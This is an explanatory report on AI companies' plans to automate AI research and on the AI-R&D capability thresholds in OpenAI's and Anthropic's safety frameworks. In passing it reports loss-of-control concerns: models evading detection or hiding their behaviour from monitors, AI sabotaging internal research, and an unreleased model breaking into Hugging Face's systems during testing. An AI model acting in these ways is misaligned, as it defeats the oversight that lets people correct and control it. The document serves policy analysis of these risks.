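# Company plans to build automated AI researchers and their pledges to pause at that capability

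## AI that does AI research, and the promises made about it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to design, code, run and analyse the experiments that lead to new AI systems. A few years ago AI did almost none of this work. In 2026 it writes most of the code at some leading companies and completes research tasks that would take a person several hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restates the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would carry out larger research projects mostly on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published policies on severe AI risks, under which the ability to automate AI R&D calls for stronger safeguards and, in some versions, a halt.

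The systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. A training run is the long computation, spread over thousands of chips, that produces or improves a model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Deployment means putting a model to use. Internal use is deployment within the company that built the model, often before any customer has access.

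Internal use matters more here than for many other risks because a model can speed up AI research without leaving the company. A safety check done only before public release may come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore has separate measures for each stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders can use the model.

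### What AI research consists of

Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves time and computing power, then design a comparison to test it. Others assemble the data, write the code, train small models on both mixes and keep those runs from crashing. The team then has to work out whether the difference is real and persuade colleagues to include the change in the next large training run. OpenAI's researchers point out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

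Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, turned this sequence into a classification. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering plans
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, tests, hardware and the serving of models to users
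- Analyse: the results of experiments and the behaviour of models
- Communicate: findings, feedback and decisions

Under these headings Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI concedes, and future AI systems might make progress in ways very different from human research. The list is still better than the usual measures, such as computing power or coding test scores, because those leave out much of the job. For example, few tests measure the ability to coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion of success, which a researcher may have to do.

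Automation has so far gone furthest in building, through coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure overstates the productivity gain because it is based on lines of code, not their quality.

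Agents also do well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The exercise is small, and the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster real training has become.

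At OpenAI, agents are good at watching training runs and much weaker at some kinds of engineering. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed on three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over those months.

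People still do most of the deciding. High-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produced up to August, and the company says that humans set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This too shows signs of changing, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real sessions because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then gave its models the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

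It is harder to establish whether all this makes AI as a whole advance faster, since a company can write far more code without building better models at the same rate. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The METR researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The study was not a controlled experiment, and readers cannot retrace much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent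 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, an "intelligence explosion". Companies use the term both for the partial loop that already exists, which people direct, and for its end point, which Anthropic describes as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The difference matters because people can still stop the partial loop.

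The parts of AI research that nobody has automated limit how much AI could speed up the whole process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI handles a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 90% of a company's work ten times faster, the overall gain is about 5.3-fold. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push the gain past tenfold while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Anthropic has already met this limit, as human review became a bottleneck when Claude produced more code. Computing power is another constraint, since experiments need chips to run, no matter how quickly an agent can design the experiments.

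Forecasts differ widely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites some economic models in which automation could compress many years of progress into months. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues the sceptical case. Anthropic says progress could flatten out because chips and energy run short or because more training does not produce good research judgement, but it considers this unlikely.

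Companies have clear reasons to automate AI research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, work that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced AI, and hopes that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. Companies also face competition. In discussing a pause, Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others stop could take the lead.

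The fear is that safety work and human oversight will fall behind. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that many safety experts doubt whether alignment would keep pace with the other abilities of systems that improve this quickly. Anthropic says the occasional misbehaviour of present models might compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. One of the main ways to notice such misbehaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that this method is becoming less reliable.

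Under Amdahl's law, the steps that humans still do limit how much the loop can speed up. These steps, such as reviewing code, checking results and approving the next run, are also largely how people oversee it. A company that wants the full gain in speed therefore has a reason to hand them to AI as well. Kaplan concludes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (RSI) without human oversight. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

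### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on managing severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can revise them, as Anthropic (2026) did in February with the third version of its policy.

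Most of these policies grew out of the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold, then a given safeguard must be in place. If the safeguard is not ready, the company delays deployment or further development until it is. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, gave an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy a model with that ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice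 probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

The rule is appealing partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain the dangerous ability. Those who expect it soon can also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to give up little beyond the cost of testing.

The testing is the weak point because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon. Developers rely mostly on easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and try to leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. A poor score on an easy test is reassuring, but a good score reveals little about whether the model could help a novice build the weapon. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no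 longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it could not show that the risk was high either. It adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A project can continue after a model crosses a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards as a result, and the company began to release the model that month.

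### A date and a condition

Developers have also named AI R&D automation as a capability to monitor and prepare for, and Anthropic covers it in its published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

An if-then commitment on AI research has the same form as one on weapons, but it covers a capability the companies are trying to build, and their own staff would be among the first to use it. A filter that made the model refuse to do AI research would defeat the purpose of building it. Companies lose little by blocking help with nerve agents, which none of them sets out to sell.

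OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Its safety commitments make further progress conditional on safeguards, and in the same post that restates the date, it promises to slow or stop developing systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI can meet both commitments if the safeguards are ready first, but it writes that it cannot assume they will be. If they are not ready as March 2028 approaches, OpenAI will have to either postpone the date or relax the condition.

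How serious this is depends on three questions. The first is whether the companies' goal and the safety threshold describe the same capability, since a system that carries out research projects under supervision might fall well short of the one a safety framework treats as dangerous. The second is what the companies have promised, which may be to add safeguards, to pause, or to pause only if others do. Anthropic, for example, has written that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The third is whether a promise to stop is credible when the company making it has staked its money and reputation on reaching that capability.

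## What companies say they are building

Company statements about automated AI research include dated targets and forecasts, which are easily confused. A dated target is a goal that a company sets itself for a particular month. A forecast is one person's estimate of when something will happen, and an employee may publish one even if the employer has no such plan. A company can also move towards an automated researcher without announcing one, because its own researchers use the coding agents it sells to build the next model.

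### OpenAI's two goals

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the researcher would itself be an AI, "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Altman hedged the 2026 goal, saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would meet it, according to Engadget's later article *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

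The livestream described the two systems only roughly. The Decoder reported that the intern would significantly speed up human research and that the 2028 system would run research projects with full autonomy. Pachocki was more precise in a later interview for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), describing the intern as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days".

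In a podcast interview published in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguished the two systems by how long each can work on its own and how specific its instructions must be. A researcher might give the intern a particular idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed with an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment".

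Getting from the intern to the researcher takes better judgement as well as longer running times, because longer tasks tend to be vaguer. Pachocki pointed out that if a mathematics problem takes a year to solve, it may be clear what would count as a solution but not at all clear what to do on the first day. A system that works for months has to set its own intermediate goals and notice when an approach is failing. People still supply much of that judgement, and Pachocki said that anyone who wants to build something larger with an intern-level system must be able to see which pieces fit together.

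OpenAI's description of the 2028 system has also changed. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it wanted an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance both deep learning (the family of methods behind current models) and alignment. The Decoder's account of the livestream described the system as fully autonomous. Some of the difference may come from the outlet's paraphrase, but building or stopping a supervised system is very different from building or stopping an autonomous one. OpenAI's September post set no test for when a system counts as an automated AI researcher, which leaves the company considerable freedom to decide whether it has met the goal.

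### The intern goal and the evidence for it

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. This is close to what Pachocki described in March, so OpenAI does not appear to have lowered its standard as the deadline approached.

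However, OpenAI's definition of an intern was loose to begin with. "Can carry out" sets no success rate, and "under human direction" sets no limit on how often a person may step in. A system that finishes one multi-day task in ten might or might not qualify. METR's best-known measure of AI progress does specify a success rate. It gives the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, traced this figure from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Those are test tasks, and a company's real research tasks may well be messier.

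OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. But these tasks amount to a working day at most, so the figures OpenAI discussed in its post are better evidence for the general claim about well-defined tasks than for the part about tasks lasting a few days.

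In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that GPT-5.6 was preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. Brown was judging his own employer's product, though he probably knows better than most people what OpenAI's interns do.

OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The table compares the usage figures in the September post with later figures from The Rundown AI and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

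| Use of agents in OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time for each human workday, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use by a researcher at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was still lower than the people's total working time. The change since then is large, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that running time does not measure discoveries, successful experiments or researchers' productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. OpenAI also values its agents' work in dollars, at the prices it charges customers,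 so that total rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they get no more done. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

According to the September post, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power by then. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents are taking over some of the troubleshooting, but it gives little indication of whether the experiments were worth running.

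The November success rates are more informative because they measure how often agents finished tasks without help. In October, the rate for tasks of two to four hours was 46%, double the rate in March. At that rate, a researcher who delegated ten such tasks could expect to step in or start again on about five. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for inference code from August to mid-October, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI had updated its method for the November comparison, so these rates are not directly comparable with the September figures.

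OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its researchers, and the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the most advanced coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they really had to lose colleagues. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of low-quality output.

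The interviews also covered where ideas come from, which is more relevant to the 2028 goal than running time is. The researchers credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. If these accounts are right, the agents have begun to contribute to a part of research that an intern usually leaves to others. But the accounts depend on people's memories of who thought of what, and OpenAI chose which ideas to examine.

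OpenAI defined "intern", collected the data and judged the result itself, but it also published unflattering numbers and cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in usage. The announcement is good evidence that agents now do a lot of work inside the company. It is much weaker evidence about how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result, which is what an automated researcher is supposed to change. Kahn reported that Pachocki published a separate post the same weekend, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

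### Anthropic's open date

Anthropic has published no comparable deadline. Its timeline in *When AI builds itself* runs from early chatbots, through agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, to agents that build and train models themselves. The last stage is dated "20XX?". Anthropic wrote that this stage is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Anthropic tries to measure its progress toward automated AI research instead of naming a date for it. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D the AI performs. The index uses Epoch AI's levels of automation and counts the AI as leading the work at level 4. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

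IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 groups of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it reached level 5.

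The underlying change may have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. The index counts work only once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a moderate improvement could have raised them all to it at about the same time. Claude also had a role in grading its own contribution, which is another reason for caution. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers had already decided to delegate.

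Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. How much such productivity gains speed up AI progress is a separate question.

Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain in productivity were about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. It also expresses doubt that a fourfold gain really occurred. By Redwood's guess, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to a doubling in the spring of 2026, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implies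 that a doubling was still far away.

METR's later finding that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had nearly doubled fits Redwood's guess better, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The comparison is imperfect because progress on well-specified tasks is only part of overall progress, and the models had improved since March. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October to AI, according to Globaia. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told it they had seen "signs of life".

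### Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-ups

Clark calls Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the three leading developers, and quotes its position that automating alignment research "should be done when feasible". That position covers only one field of research and sets no date. In 2025 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected automated AI researchers to arrive within a few years, but his forecast doesn't commit the company to anything.

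According to Clark, Meta has automated work in a narrower area, using language models to write optimised kernels for its own systems. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a chip, and faster kernels let a company train and run models with fewer chips. The work suits AI because it is easy to check whether a new kernel gives the right answer in less time. A company can automate a task like this, and benefit in every later training run, without planning to automate the choice of research directions.

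Some start-ups have made automated AI research their central purpose. Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million for it when Clark wrote in May 2026. Mirendil describes its goal as "building systems that excel at AI R&D". Neither statement contains a date. Google or Meta could give up on automated research and still have large businesses, but a start-up of this kind that stopped at that capability would be giving up the reason investors funded it.

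### What employees expect

Clark's essay contains one of the most specific forecasts by anyone at a leading developer. Clark puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement, meaning a leading model that can train its own successor autonomously, at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027. This is more demanding than OpenAI's goal for March 2028, which OpenAI could declare met with an AI researcher that works well under supervision.

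The forecast depends on a distinction between engineering and ideas. Clark thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. For example, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Systems did less well at improving small models through further training. The best scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions human teams produced.

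Original ideas are harder for AI to produce, which is why Clark did not expect full automation by 2027. But AI may not need many of them. Clark argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Anthropic makes nearly the same argument and uses the same Thomas Edison remark about inspiration and perspiration, so the essay and the company's publication should not count as two independent opinions. A sceptic could reply that the rare ideas, such as the transformer design that today's language models depend on, made the routine work worth doing. Clark partly accepts this, concluding that current methods probably have some fundamental deficiency if full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028.

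The evidence on ideas has changed since May. The Rundown AI reported that in October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Pachocki has said that skill in mathematical reasoning carries over to AI research, and that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. But a proof is either right or wrong, while a research team may need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea for a new model is any good. The reports that Codex contributed to pretraining are more direct evidence, but there is far less of it.

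### Coding agents as the common route

OpenAI and Anthropic are both approaching automated research through products they already sell. Pachocki expects "a steady evolution" from Codex towards systems that run for longer with less supervision. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who has no connection to OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that people were excited about automating longer research projects largely because coding agents had succeeded. People who can delegate substantial programming tasks naturally ask what else they could delegate.

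OpenAI's research, customer support and legal departments all use its Codex tool. According to OpenAI, median use in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same period, use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. A version that works for longer without losing track of its task is more useful both to a lawyer and to someone training the next model, so it is difficult to say which improvements belong to a programme for automating AI research and which to an ordinary product.

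When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take a person two to three days. By the same rough measure of human working time, the task was about as long as those OpenAI had in mind for its intern. Claude did it with a coding agent that Anthropic had never presented as an automated researcher.

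## The capability levels that safety frameworks set for AI research

A capability threshold has to be more exact than OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher, because a company's safeguards depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Developers define their thresholds for AI research by comparing the AI with research staff, for example by whether it could replace them, or by measuring how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use both methods.

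### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had a broad category called Model Autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split up this category in April 2025. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, like cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, so OpenAI sets thresholds for it and tests models against them. The abilities to act for long periods without direction and to survive and replicate became subjects for further research, without thresholds. OpenAI singled out self-improvement because AI capabilities might accelerate quickly, in a way that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo.

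OpenAI also reduced the number of levels from four in the first version to two. In general, a model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches High for AI self-improvement when it helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with the same researchers in 2024. A model that greatly helped only a few specialists would probably not qualify, because the threshold is based on the effect on the whole research staff. The assistant in this comparison is an engineer, who mostly builds and runs experiments that others have chosen.

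The fixed 2024 baseline also matters because improvements from successive models add up against it. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the previous year's working conditions, which would already include that year's agents, each improvement might look modest.

Critical means that the model is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates here with fully automated AI R&D. There are two ways to meet this definition:

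- Leading indicator: the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- Lagging indicator: the model brings about a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace holds for several months.

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. This implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. At the faster pace, a company would complete about three generations in three months, compared with roughly two thirds of one in 2024. The lagging indicator can therefore confirm that a model is Critical only after several generations. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman" or name a test for it. An outside review of the framework's second version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework leaves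 out the details of the tests, which readers have to look for in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The scale has three tiers for loss of control, a category that includes self-improvement. At tier 2, a model roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. At tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

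The tiers do not measure how fast AI is progressing. They also combine a model's skill at work with its skill at concealment, so it is unclear which tier would fit a model that could automate research but that people could still monitor reliably. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that High and Critical remain the more important levels.

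### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The change had become more urgent because OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model, during testing, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

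OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is more about safeguards than capability levels. OpenAI wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to better account for future models and the environments they work in. It proposed no new definition of High or Critical for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. When it reported on Astra's cybersecurity abilities on 1 September, it still applied the April 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of that month, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The April 2025 levels for AI self-improvement therefore seem to be in force.

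OpenAI has also begun to use a simpler kind of threshold. Its August monitoring rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is one of its own models. Judging whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol is probably easier than judging whether it would help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. But the threshold is based on Sol's general capability, and OpenAI does not tie it to AI research.

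According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is an exact number, unlike the 2025 levels, but a good score does not show whether the model can run a research project. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

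### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, of September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. It added the new threshold because it was concerned that AI might improve faster than people could evaluate it, and because it thought automated AI research could be an early sign that AI would automate research in other fields.

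In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was generally more worried about the AI sabotaging work inside the company than about someone stealing the model.

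Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, a complete rewrite in February 2026, described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic explained in version 3.1, in April, that it meant the second.

Whether the threshold measures productivity or the rate of progress makes a large difference. In Anthropic's March poll, the median employee said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. By that estimate, Anthropic would have been well past a threshold based on productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is harder, because progress does not necessarily speed up as much as productivity does. Anthropic presented the revision as mostly a clarification, though in the changelog it also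 acknowledged some substantive changes.

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the definition. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a single threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains". In principle it covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, which is easier to assess and probably suits the strengths of current models.

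A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. For example, if these employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all of their work for $5 billion a year would qualify. The threshold would apply even if Anthropic kept all of these employees.

This is a much higher bar than AI R&D-4, which required only the automation of entry-level work. A system that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed the lower 2025 level but would not meet this part of the 2026 definition. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

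The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and it would have to be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. The trend would also have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

### From 9 times to 81 times

Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with an example in which developers normally triple their computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Effective scale therefore grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a normal year. A developer that doubles this rate makes two years' progress in one, so its effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in that year.

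Effective scale compounds, so if a normal year multiplies it by *g*, a year at *k* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*. With *g* = 9, doubling the rate gives an 81-fold increase over the year, and an 18-fold increase corresponds to only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall, if computing power still grows threefold a year because automated researchers cannot build chip factories any faster. To reach a total of 81 in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold (3 × 27 = 81). They normally improve threefold a year, so a 27-fold improvement equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total would be 27 (3 × 9), or one and a half times the normal rate of overall progress.

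A company could also reach the 81-fold total by buying far more chips, with computing power growing 27-fold and algorithms improving threefold as usual. Anthropic would not count this, because the extra computing power would explain the acceleration. The threshold also excludes acceleration caused by hiring more people or by general gains in productivity. These causes may be hard to separate in practice, since a company automating its research is likely to be buying chips and hiring at the same time.

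The factors of three are only an illustration. To establish what a normal year is, Anthropic uses two baselines: the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be double both. Because the historical baseline covers several generations, a single exceptional model cannot raise it. The baseline also excludes progress that AI has already sped up, a rule that will be harder to follow as fewer recent models are built without much help from AI.

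Anthropic also has to decide how to measure capabilities as a whole. It says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on the evaluations it will use. METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate is close to a doubling, but it covers only clearly defined tasks.

### Fast compared with what?

The July revision also addressed a case raised in discussion, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress stays level or even slows. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

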